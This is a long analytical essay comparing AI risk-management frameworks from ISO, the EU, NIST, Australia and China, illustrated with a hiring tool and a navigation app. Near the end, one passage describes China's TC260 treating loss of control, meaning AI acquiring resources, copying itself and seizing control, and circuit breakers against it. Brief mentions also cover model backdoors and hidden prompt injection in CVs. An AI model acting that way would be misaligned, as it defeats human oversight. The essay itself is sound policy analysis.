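- exposure: 10,000,000 extra car journeys a year through these streets
- hazardous event: a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on 1 journey in 10,000, which makes 1,000 times a year
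- failure to avoid the harm: in 4% of these cases the driver can't stop in time, so 40 pedestrians a year suffer serious injuries

The company's objectives are to shorten journeys and to earn $100 million a year from advertising. Injured pedestrians nearly always sue the driver, so the company expects to pay one claim of $1 million every twenty years:

- expected cost: $1,000,000 / 20 = $50,000 a year
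- share of revenue: $50,000 / $100,000,000 = 0.05%

The risk is tiny relative to these objectives, and the shorter journeys count as a positive effect. Under Guide 51, however, forty serious injuries a year is a large risk, regardless of who pays for them.

The two documents also lead to different remedies. Under ISO 31000 the company could share the risk by buying insurance, which would improve its own position, but forty people a year would still get hurt. Guide 51 puts safer design first, such as keeping the app's routes off these streets when children are walking to school. Protective devices come next, perhaps a cap on the number of cars the app sends down one street. Warnings to users come last, because people may ignore them.

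Under ISO 31000's definition, the forty pedestrians would have counted in full if the company had made avoiding injuries one of its objectives, but nothing in the definition requires it to, so they depend on its goodwill. Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that the company chose its objectives badly, and that ISO also recommends that decisions take account of consequences for people outside the organisation. The broad definition is also useful to a company deciding whether to enter a new market, which has to weigh gains against losses. Guide 51 doesn't help with that decision.

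A strict user of Guide 51 might record no harm when the hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, because the applicant has suffered no injury or property damage, at least not directly. Discrimination can therefore fall outside both definitions. Somebody also has to decide what society's current values are, and a company that decides this for itself may choose an answer that suits its own interests.

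ISO's AI standards don't resolve the conflict between definitions of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 uses the ISO 31000 definition, and includes a note that international standards define risk in "significantly different" ways and that this often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty", with no mention of objectives, but its requirements include identifying risks that help an organisation achieve its "AI objectives" or prevent it from doing so. A note also allows an organisation to adopt a definition from its own sector, such as the one in Guide 51, so two companies with the same certificate can mean different things by "risk".

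### Why the EU commissioned its own standards

The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including many hiring tools, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51 but covers harm to rights as well as physical damage, so a hiring tool that marks down foreign qualifications clearly poses a risk under the act.

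Companies can show that they comply with EU law by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Using one is voluntary. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law. Europe prefers to reuse international standards, so the ISO texts were obvious candidates.

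The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, found them unsuitable. In a 2024 brief, JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, it made several objections:

- Existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the act protects individuals.
- That work often concentrates on the organisation, while the act regulates products.
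- A document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity.

The last objection alone rules out ISO/IEC 23894, which gives advice rather than requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the act demands. A vendor could have excellent policies, regular audits and committed managers and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates.

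ISO/IEC 42001 meets part of this objection, because it doesn't protect only the organisation. It requires an "AI system impact assessment", in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The navigation company would have to consider the pedestrians even if its objectives didn't mention them, and the hiring tool's vendor would have to consider the applicants.

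The reply doesn't go far enough for the AI Act, however. An organisation can assess the effects on people thoroughly and then judge them by its own criteria, and its managers accept whatever risk remains. The JRC wanted companies to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work. But a company can meet a requirement to assess its impacts without showing that a particular product passed such a test.

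Two European standards are meant to fill the gap. One is CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. In the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with everything the act requires of providers. An annex matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the ISO standard can reuse some of its work.

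The other, EN 18228, is on risk management and is still unfinished. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. Germany's standards body took comments on the draft until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). There is still some time to finish the standard, because the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

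The European draft doesn't set acceptable levels of risk either. It requires providers to establish their own objective criteria, so two vendors can set very different limits, as two employers can under the NIST framework. The draft does change whose harm counts, which is an improvement for job applicants.

CEN has adopted both of ISO's AI standards as European standards, ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024 and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, the latter as *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). "EN" in a standard's name means that CEN has adopted the text, but a company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only if the standard is listed in the Official Journal.

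### Planning for frontier models

ISO's AI standards mainly address narrow systems, such as a tool that only ranks CVs. Ziosi and colleagues examined developers' attempts to apply established risk management to frontier models. They kept the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but preferred Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51 gives more targeted guidance when the main aim is protecting human life and physical integrity. They also excluded sharing or accepting a risk from their list of remedies, since neither reduces the harm.

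That choice suits a model that might help cause a disaster, but Guide 51's narrow idea of harm makes it less suitable when an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants. Ziosi and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that tests of a model's capabilities don't reveal risks to fundamental rights.

They found ten open problems in the planning stage alone, where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria, and several of these concern scope. Guide 51 calls for an assessment of foreseeable misuse, which is manageable for a hiring tool with one purpose but harder for a frontier model, which has far more uses. Most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Boundaries are also unclear, because one firm can be both a customer and a developer. There is no standard way to list the models, data and software that a system depends on, so a faulty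 component can be left out of the scope.

Regulators try to simplify scoping by sorting systems into categories, such as high and low risk. Companies can game the definitions to get into a less demanding category, and a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

Organisations normally set objectives at the start and revise them later, but the developer of a frontier model may not know enough at the start to set sensible ones. Analysing the risks may then show that its objectives should have been different.

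The criteria are perhaps the most troubling part. Safety engineers traditionally compare residual risk with a fixed limit. Many AI developers instead measure "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. But AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. If every company compares itself with the latest model on the market, total risk can climb while each step looks small. Suppose each release is 10% riskier than the one before:

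- after one release: 1.1 times the original risk
- after eight releases: 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times the original risk

The risk has more than doubled, although no company has ever reported an increase of more than 10%. A fixed baseline would reveal this increase, but companies would have to agree on one.

Developers also lack a good method for deciding whether to release a model when they can't quantify the harms. Cost-benefit analysis is popular, but it works badly when uncertainty is deep or when effects on the public have no price. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option against many possible futures. A developer could ask, for example, whether a release would still be acceptable if the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for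 frontier AI.

The paper labels each open problem by its cause. Of the ten in the planning stage, five come from a poor fit with established risk management and five from poor implementation of things that people already agree on. None comes from a lack of scientific consensus. If that is right, developers can't excuse weak planning by saying that more research is needed first. The labels are debatable, though. The paper attributes the confusion over baselines to poor implementation, but companies use four different baselines between them and don't seem to agree on which is right.

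### What a 42001 certificate shows

An accredited body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, usually for three years with an audit every year. The certificate is useful because it shows that an outsider has checked whether the organisation does what the standard requires, and nobody performs a comparable check for the NIST framework. For instance, if the navigation company had never assessed its effects on people, the auditor should notice and demand a correction.

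It doesn't show that the company's app is safe. The auditor could confirm that the company had counted the forty injured pedestrians, compared that number with its own criteria and got a manager's approval. But the standard sets no limit that would let the auditor object that forty is too many.

The certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. An organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system and may include only one part of the business. It can leave out controls from the reference list if it gives reasons. To know what the certificate covers, a customer therefore needs to see the stated scope and the list of controls, but the organisation has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

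There is little evidence of how many organisations use these standards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the de facto certifiable standard for AI governance, but gives no count of certificates. Adoption by CEN is weak evidence of demand, because its national members have to publish every European standard whether or not companies in their country want it. Even a full count of certificates would show only how many organisations had passed an audit. To find out whether the standard reduces harm, researchers would need to compare accidents and wrongful decisions at certified companies with those at similar companies that never applied for certification.

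## NIST's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy

Before NIST started on AI, it had already written two voluntary frameworks, the Cybersecurity Framework of 2014 and the Privacy Framework of 2020. In the 2021 concept paper, NIST called the structure it proposed for AI "similar" to theirs. That structure has three parts:

- The **core** is a list of outcomes, such as having backups that work.
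- A **profile** is an organisation's own selection from the core. An organisation can write one profile for the outcomes it achieves now and another for those it wants, and use the gap between them as its plan of work. (The companion documents for a sector or technology, described earlier, are "community profiles" in this vocabulary.)
- **Implementation tiers** describe how thoroughly an organisation manages risk.

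The AI framework ended up with a core and profiles but no tiers.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

President Obama ordered the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2013. NIST published it a year later for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. It had five functions, which an employer could apply to the records in its hiring system:

- **Identify:** list where it keeps applicants' records and who can open them.
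- **Protect:** encrypt the records and limit access.
- **Detect:** notice when somebody copies thousands of files at night.
- **Respond:** shut the intruder out and tell the applicants.
- **Recover:** restore the records from a backup.

The four tiers run from Partial to Adaptive. At Tier 1 (Partial), staff deal with problems as they come up. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), managers have approved some practices, but not every department follows them. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), a formal policy covers the whole organisation, and at Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation also changes its practices in response to incidents and new threats. NIST doesn't expect every organisation to reach Tier 4, and doing so would waste many small firms' money.

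In February 2024 NIST released version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, for organisations of every kind. Widening the audience changed the text fairly little. NIST dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and published short guides for particular readers, including small businesses. It also added a sixth function, Govern, for policy, responsibilities, oversight and suppliers, although much of this material had been under Identify in the older version. The number of detailed outcomes in the core went from 108 to 106. NIST could probably widen the audience with so few changes because a bakery and a power station need many of the same things, such as backups and control over who can log in.

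There is little evidence on how widely the Cybersecurity Framework has been adopted, even though it is well known. Dimensional Research (2016) surveyed 338 IT and security professionals in the United States for *Trends in Security Framework Adoption*. About 29% worked for organisations that used the framework. About 70% regarded it as best practice, and half saw the investment it required as a barrier. Tenable, a security company, paid for the survey, and people who answer surveys about security frameworks are probably keener on them than most.

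In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined use of the cybersecurity framework by its original audience. Nine agencies shared responsibility for 16 infrastructure sectors. Two had a method for measuring how far organisations had adopted the framework, two were developing one, and five had none. None of the nine had collected figures on whether security had improved across a sector. The lack of figures for the AI framework is not surprising, given that the government could not count users of a six-year-old framework in sectors it already oversaw.

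### The Privacy Framework

NIST announced the Privacy Framework in 2018 and published version 1.0 in January 2020, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. NIST (2026) announced the final version 1.1 on 8 December 2026.

In the draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, NIST (2025) uses smart electricity meters to explain why privacy needs a separate framework. These meters record a household's electricity use in enough detail to reveal what people do at home. Some communities objected to them even though the meters were working as intended and nobody had stolen any data, so even perfect data security would not have stopped households from feeling watched.

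NIST therefore starts from problems that individuals may experience when an organisation handles data about them. These range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, lost money and physical harm. Suppose a hiring tool infers from a career gap that an applicant has been ill. The employer would work through the risk in this order:

1. Identify the "data action", NIST's term for any single operation on data, such as collecting, using, sharing or deleting it. Here it is the inference about illness.
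2. Estimate how likely the action is to cause a problem for applicants.
3. Assess the effect on them, such as a lost job.
4. Work out what follows for the employer, which might be a penalty, fewer applicants, a worse reputation or damage to its internal culture.

A user of ISO 31000 begins with the organisation's objectives, so they may leave out a harm that doesn't affect those objectives. A user of the Privacy Framework considers the applicant's lost job before considering how it affects the employer. NIST also separates privacy risk from compliance risk, because an organisation can obey every applicable law and still cause people problems.

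The organisation still makes the decision, though, and its options resemble those in ISO 31000. NIST counts privacy notices and consent mechanisms as ways to share risk with individuals. "Sharing" is too favourable a term, because an applicant who ticks a consent box is as likely to suffer from the inference as she was before, and she may have no real choice if she wants the job.

Different ways of protecting privacy can also conflict. If an employer encrypts records so that its own staff can't read them, it limits what they can observe. But it may then be unable to give an applicant her record when she asks for it, which reduces her control. NIST recommends weighing such conflicts case by case and doesn't rank the values.

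### What version 1.1 adds on AI

Version 1.1 of the Privacy Framework has a new section on AI. According to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026), the section covers machine learning, large language models and automated tools that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A developer may train a model on data that people never agreed to share. Once in use, the model may infer things about people that they never disclosed, or carry bias from its training data into decisions about them.

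The draft also mentions attacks on models. In "membership inference", for instance, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can harm that person if the data came from a clinic.

NIST mostly connects these risks to outcomes that were already in the core or that it reorganised for the new version. An organisation can assign responsibility for privacy to the people who work on AI, review its policies as the risks change, remove identifying details, and let people state how it may use their data. This is useful for a privacy officer who already knows the framework, but it gives a developer little new technical advice.

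In one example in the draft, a measure that protects privacy can make another AI risk worse. A developer can train a model on synthetic data, which are artificial records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. Generating these records with differential privacy adds random noise, so that they reveal very little about whether any one person was in the original data. NIST warns that generating data this way can skew the results and introduce bias.

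The following numbers are invented. A vendor's real records include 5,000 applicants with local degrees and 40 with a foreign nursing qualification, and the noise shifts each count by 20:

- local degrees: 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%
- foreign nursing qualification: 20 / 40 = 50%

The distortion is negligible for the large group but severe for the small one, so a team checking the tool for fairness should probably reject the data, even though a privacy team would approve it.

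Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* reports that NIST also shortened the final version by moving the instructions for use and two appendices to the web. One of those appendices had defined the tiers in the draft. Most people who commented on the draft wanted more supporting material, and NIST is now preparing implementation guidance, a new guide for small businesses and a mapping to the Cybersecurity Framework.

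### How the AI framework differs

| | Cybersecurity Framework | Privacy Framework | AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Usually the organisation first, often its customers too | Individuals and groups first, then the organisation | People, organisations and ecosystems, in no set order |
| How settled the measures are | Mostly settled: backups, encryption, access control | Partly settled, but the values behind them can conflict | Least settled, especially for fairness and very large risks |
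| Is there an attacker? | Usually, though accidents count too | Only where privacy and cybersecurity overlap | Sometimes |
| Tiers | Yes | Yes | No |

Attackers adapt, which limits what a security test can show. If an employer blocks one way into its database, an intruder will look for another, so last year's clean record is weak evidence about next year. Nobody is trying to make the hiring tool mark down foreign qualifications, so engineers can measure and correct that fault without an opponent working around the fix. But people inside the employer may disagree about whether a low ranking was a fault at all, while security staff agree that the intruder should be kept out.

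The AI framework has to cover both situations. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is an attacker, and a security team can treat her as one.

ITI (2022) told NIST that standards for many of the outcomes in the first draft were still being developed, and that some might not exist. NIST keeps an online catalogue that links the outcomes in its cybersecurity framework to published standards and other guidance, so a user can go from "control access" to a detailed method. ITI wanted the same for AI. The shortage is less severe now that ISO and IEC have published their AI standards, but they don't include a method an employer could use to find out how many good applicants its tool has rejected.

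ITI also asked for a separate function called Respond, drawing on cybersecurity, where organisations plan for incidents because they know some will occur. NIST left incident response under its other functions. That is defensible, since an organisation can write the same plan under any heading, but a manager who knows the Cybersecurity Framework will look for a Respond function.

### Why the AI framework has no tiers

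In the concept paper, NIST proposed tiers to help organisations judge whether they had the processes and resources to manage AI risk. Resources included engineering tools and engineers with AI expertise. Three months later, NIST left tiers out of the first draft without giving a reason. In a note to reviewers, visible in Avanade's annotated copy, NIST said it might add tiers later if stakeholders considered them helpful.

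Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) argued against including tiers in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. They doubted that tiers would have great value for many users, and thought leaving them out might avoid confusion with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. Version 1.0 of the framework has no tiers either.

The two sets of tiers would have been confusing because they measure different things. The EU sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to people, while NIST's tiers sort organisations by how they manage risk. For example, a hiring tool would be near the top of the EU's scale, but a careless employer using it would be at the bottom of NIST's. NIST could have avoided the confusion by choosing another name, so the doubt about the value of its tiers matters more.

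An invented case shows what tiers could add. Two employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 qualified applicants a month. An update raises the rate of wrongful rejections from 3% to 8%, or 50 more people a month. One employer has Tier 3 habits and reviews a sample every month. The other is at Tier 1 and waits for complaints:

- Tier 3, fault found after one month: 50 extra wrongful rejections
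- Tier 1, fault found after a year: 50 × 12 = 600

Before the update, both employers had the same tool and the same error rate, and only their tiers would have distinguished them. A tier is also easier to explain to a board of directors than a list of outcomes.

However, organisations choose their own tier. If a large customer demanded Tier 3 from its suppliers, most of them would soon claim to have reached it. A high tier is also less informative when the measures are unsettled, because an employer can diligently repeat a bad test every month. Restoring tiers would probably help managers who want to assess their own organisation honestly. Applicants and customers should give a supplier's claimed tier very little weight, at least until someone independent checks it.

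### Using the three frameworks together

Industry groups wanted NIST to explain how the frameworks fit together. ITI asked for a diagram of the overlap or a detailed mapping, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for a better connection between them.

The two older frameworks are easier to combine because they share a high-level structure, as NIST points out in Biometric Update's *NIST updates Privacy Framework to better align with new Cybersecurity Framework*. The draft of Privacy Framework 1.1 offers two ways to combine them. An organisation can use all five privacy functions and add Govern, Detect, Respond and Recover from the Cybersecurity Framework for data breaches. Or it can use all six cybersecurity functions and add every privacy function except Protect, which the cybersecurity functions already cover.

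The AI framework doesn't fit as neatly, because Map, Measure and Manage have no direct counterparts. NIST's draft AI profile for the Cybersecurity Framework (the "Cyber AI Profile") instead brings AI into the cybersecurity structure. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile is for organisations that develop or use AI, want to use it in their defences, or face attackers who use it. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of security safeguards to particular uses of AI.

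The employer could use the profile to stop applicants from manipulating the tool with hidden text, to use AI software to spot intruders, and to prepare for convincing phishing emails. None of these measures would test whether the tool ranks honest applicants fairly. An organisation that adopted only the Cyber AI Profile could reasonably say that it followed NIST's guidance on AI, even though it had examined only a small part of the harm.

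An organisation eventually has to pay for managing all these risks from the same budget. Enterprise risk management is the practice of handling an organisation's risks as one portfolio, so that its leaders can compare the risk of a cyber attack with that of a fire or a strike. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published on 22 October, applies this practice to technology. Teams at lower levels list their risks in registers, which the organisation then combines into an enterprise risk profile for senior leaders.

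AI is one of the technologies the draft covers, under its new federal name. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says that organisations should be able to express technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", which lets executives compare them with other kinds of risk. NIST took comments until 7 December.

### Does enterprise risk management count only harm to the enterprise?

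Money, mission and reputation all belong to the organisation, so one might object that the calculation will ignore harm to people outside it. The table below shows invented figures for testing this objection. Each year there is a 2% chance that thieves will steal the employer's applicant database, which would cost applicants $1 million and the employer $4 million. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year. Each loses $3,000 in wages before finding other work, and one of them wins $30,000 from the employer.

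| Risk | Expected yearly loss to applicants | Expected yearly loss to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen database | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Wrongful rejections | $3,000,000 | $30,000 |

If only the last column reaches the executives, the stolen database is the bigger problem and gets the money. Counting both columns, the wrongful rejections are about thirty times as costly. (Other people get those jobs, so the loss to society as a whole is smaller. That is no comfort to the people rejected.)

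NIST has a reasonable defence for treating privacy as a business risk. The web page for its *Privacy Framework* describes the framework as a tool to improve individuals' privacy "through enterprise risk management". The draft of version 1.1 explains that executives already understand lost revenue and bad publicity. If a privacy team can show that harm to individuals leads to those losses, executives can weigh privacy against other risks when they allocate money. A team that didn't put its concerns in business terms might well get no funding.

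Translating harm to people into a cost to the organisation works when those people can respond in ways that damage the organisation. Customers of a shop can go elsewhere after a scandal. A household with a smart meter usually can't choose another company to run its local power lines, and a rejected applicant was never a customer and may not know that a tool ranked her. In the last two cases, the harm can be large while the organisation loses almost nothing.

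Harm to an organization's "mission" can more easily include harm to the people it serves. A public hospital exists to treat patients, so an AI system that harms them damages the hospital's mission even if nobody sues. The same is true of a benefits agency that wrongly turns people away. The objection is therefore much weaker for public bodies than for a company whose mission is to sell something.

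NIST's guidance doesn't exclude harm to people outside the organisation, either. NIST's 2012 guide has a rating scale that includes catastrophic effects on society, and an organisation could use it in its risk registers. But readers of the Cybersecurity Framework have to follow two references to find the scale, and few busy managers will do so.

The objection is right about what can happen to the figures as they move up the organisation, but it would be wrong to conclude that enterprise risk management requires an organisation to ignore outsiders. The employer could send its executives both columns and set a limit on harm to applicants before anyone compares costs. The October draft gives it little reason to do so, because NIST's stated aim is to help executives divide resources among competing risks, and a company can do that with the last column alone.

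## Government guidance in Australia and China

Australia and China both publish voluntary national guidance on AI risk, and both have rewritten it since 2024. Australia's guidance starts from tasks that an organisation should carry out, such as putting somebody in charge of its AI systems, while China's starts from a list of things that can go wrong. In September 2025 China replaced its separate advice for developers, service providers and users with advice for each stage of a system's life. In October, by contrast, Australia split its single standard into two versions for different readers.

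### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's first attempt was the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 5 September 2024. Its ten "guardrails" are tasks rather than limits. For example, an organisation should test its systems, tell people when AI has made a decision about them, and keep records that an outsider can check. This first version focused on deployers and left most of the technical advice for developers until later.

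On the same day, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, in a release carried by Scimex, an Australian science news service. Nine of them closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth would have required organisations to show compliance through an assessment, whereas the tenth voluntary guardrail covers consulting a system's stakeholders. A company could therefore use the voluntary standard to prepare for a law that might follow.

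The government had some reason to think firms needed help. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, had commissioned the *Responsible AI Index 2024*, a survey of 413 executives. About 78% believed their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly, but the survey found this to be correct in only 29% of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices it covered. The survey came too early to show whether the standard worked, and it relied on executives' reports about their own firms, so the real position may have been worse.

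### One set of practices in two versions

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), dated 21 October, is the first update to the standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says industry had asked for clearer, simpler and more actionable advice. The Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, cut redundant language and added developers to the audience.

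The centre wrote two documents, presumably because it is hard to simplify the guidance and extend it to developers in a single text. Developers need technical detail that a small firm has no use for. *Foundations* is for organisations starting out with AI and gives each practice about a page. *Implementation practices* is longer and is written for governance specialists and technical staff.

Both use the same six headings. The table applies these headings to the hiring tool and matches them with the old guardrails by subject, so the matches are approximate.

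| Practice (2025) | Closest guardrails (2024) | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Accountability | Name a manager who answers for the tool |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Ways for affected people to challenge a decision; consulting stakeholders | Work out which applicants might lose out, and give them somewhere to complain |
| Measure and manage risks | Risk management | Decide what rate of wrongful rejections is too high |
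| Share essential information | Informing users; openness between suppliers and customers; records | Tell applicants that a tool ranks them, and get the vendor's test results |
| Test and monitor | Testing and monitoring; data quality and security | Check the rankings before use and regularly afterwards |
| Maintain human control | Human oversight | Let a recruiter overrule a ranking |

A ten-person firm gains the most from Australia's split of its guidance into a short and a longer version. NIST has one main text for all readers, so such a firm has to work out for itself which parts apply. In Australia, its office manager can read the short version in half an hour. Both versions use the same headings, so if the manager asks a vendor what it does under "Test and monitor", each has a page on it, though the vendor's is longer.

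Letting each organisation choose its own version is the weak point. An employer that trains the hiring tool further on its own records has become partly a developer, but may still think of itself as a beginner and read *Foundations*. The 2024 survey makes this more worrying, since firms that overrate their own practices are the least likely to look for a longer document.

The contents list of the longer version, in the National AI Centre's July 2026 copy, includes several useful sections that are missing from the contents list of *Foundations*. One covers the harms of AI systems from a "human-centred perspective", and another covers risks to the organisation. Keeping the two apart makes it harder for an employer to treat a lawsuit and a wrongful rejection as the same kind of problem. Other sections cover the attributes of a system that raise its level of risk and general laws that may apply.

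The shorter list also makes some protections easier to miss. In 2024 the right of affected people to challenge a decision had its own guardrail, which was close to what the ACLU had wanted from NIST. None of the six new headings mentions this right. A manager who skims them will learn to test the tool and share information, but not that a rejected applicant should be able to object. Record-keeping for outside assessors has also lost its own heading.

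The new list no longer closely matches the proposed mandatory guardrails either, but that matters less than it once did. The QLDR's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025) reported that the guardrails were still pending when the new guidance appeared. The government's National AI Plan, released that December, relied mainly on existing laws and didn't take them forward. The guidance seems to have changed little since. The July 2026 copies are still dated October 2025, and the National AI Centre lists the same six practices in the short version.

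### China's list of risks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 has issued a new version of the framework every September since 2024. It released the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from the state news site 新华网.

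Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (TC260, 2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society and the environment, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Version 3.0 keeps all three classes.

| Class | What it covers | In the hiring tool |
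|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Reasoning that nobody can explain, biased or poisoned training data, stolen models, hidden backdoors | It learned from biased hiring records |
| Application risks | False content, leaked secrets, cyber attacks, help with weapons, errors in cars and medicine | A recruiter pastes applicants' records into a public chatbot |
| Wider (or "derivative") risks | Lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water, emotional dependence on AI | Many employers need fewer recruiters |

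The classes overlap. Version 1.0 lists algorithmic bias under inherent risks and discrimination against whole groups under application risks, so a tool that marks down foreign qualifications fits both. The overlap makes it less likely that a harm is omitted, but the engineers and the personnel department may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

The main advantage of starting from risks is that each one can be paired with a remedy, as TC260 does throughout. To reduce the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training data and be able to trace who uses the system. Developers can act on these measures more easily than on an instruction such as "Measure and manage risks".

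Pairing risks with remedies also shows where there is no good remedy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, examine how version 2.0 treats open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 recognised that a defect in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain one for their own purposes. Its remedy was to say that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer reasonably call this unsatisfying, though they also consider it significant that a Chinese authority had named the risk at all.

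A list of risks goes out of date quickly, and TC260 has had to issue three versions of its framework while NIST has kept one. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee explains that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, that cyber attacks using AI have become more automated, and that online dangers increasingly spill over into the physical world. The new version has three appendices, and by far the longest is on managing the risks of AI agents.

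### Risk levels without probabilities

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

The Chinese method grades risk by a model's capability, its number of users and where it is used. It doesn't include likelihood, so assessors can assign a level without first agreeing on the chance of a disaster. A highly capable model with 100 million users, including power station operators, would get a high risk level even if a disaster was unlikely.

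But the method can't distinguish a careful product from a careless one. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants gets the same level as one that wrongly rejects 8%, if both are equally capable and have the same number of users. The levels are useful for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny, but they don't replace that scrutiny.

### Loss of human control

In every version of its framework, TC260 has named the possibility of AI taking control from people, and it has given this more prominence each time. NIST, by contrast, dropped alignment after its 2021 concept paper.

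| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | The same, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI that improves itself, at a speed and in a direction people may not foresee or control |
| Where it appears | Last in the list of ethical risks | Also in a new principle on preventing loss of control | The same principle, and the preface |
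| Main response | Emergency controls in key sectors | People keep the final decision at critical stages; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Keeps the principles for trustworthy AI and adds a risk framework for agents |

In version 1.0, TC260 offered two measures against ethical risks. The first was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the second was to have emergency controls in places such as government departments and critical infrastructure. Neither would help a developer find out whether a model was inclined to seek power.

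Version 2.0 was better, because a circuit breaker is at least aimed at the right problem. It works only if someone notices in time and the system can't get around it, however, and "extreme situations" doesn't tell an operator when to press the button. (AI companies try to settle this beforehand with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.)

In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describes the new aim of keeping technology under human control as a "major leap". Wang was writing on the regulator's own website, so a favourable view was to be expected. Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in both what it says and what it does. Version 3.0 supports them on what China says, since TC260's statement of principles describes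 promoting innovation as the "first priority".

### Political and social harms

Some of the harms in the Chinese list are to the state or the existing social order. In version 1.0, TC260 included threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", by which it meant spreading fake news and images, interfering in other countries' affairs and using automated accounts to steer public debate. It listed export restrictions by "certain countries" as a risk to the chip supply. It also expected AI to change traditional views on employment, fertility and education, and to make the social order harder to keep stable.

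Most people would consider several of these harmful. Forged footage can start a panic in any country, and NIST's Generative AI Profile covers it too. But a change in people's views on having children isn't obviously a harm, and a developer who acted on that entry would have to decide which views its chatbot should encourage.

The remedies can also cause harm. TC260 wants technical means to identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulate them by law. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble will block too much rather than too little, and version 1.0 does not list overblocking as a risk. The White House raised a similar concern about free speech when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation. The two governments have reached opposite conclusions about whether misinformation belongs in a risk framework, and both decisions were at least partly political.

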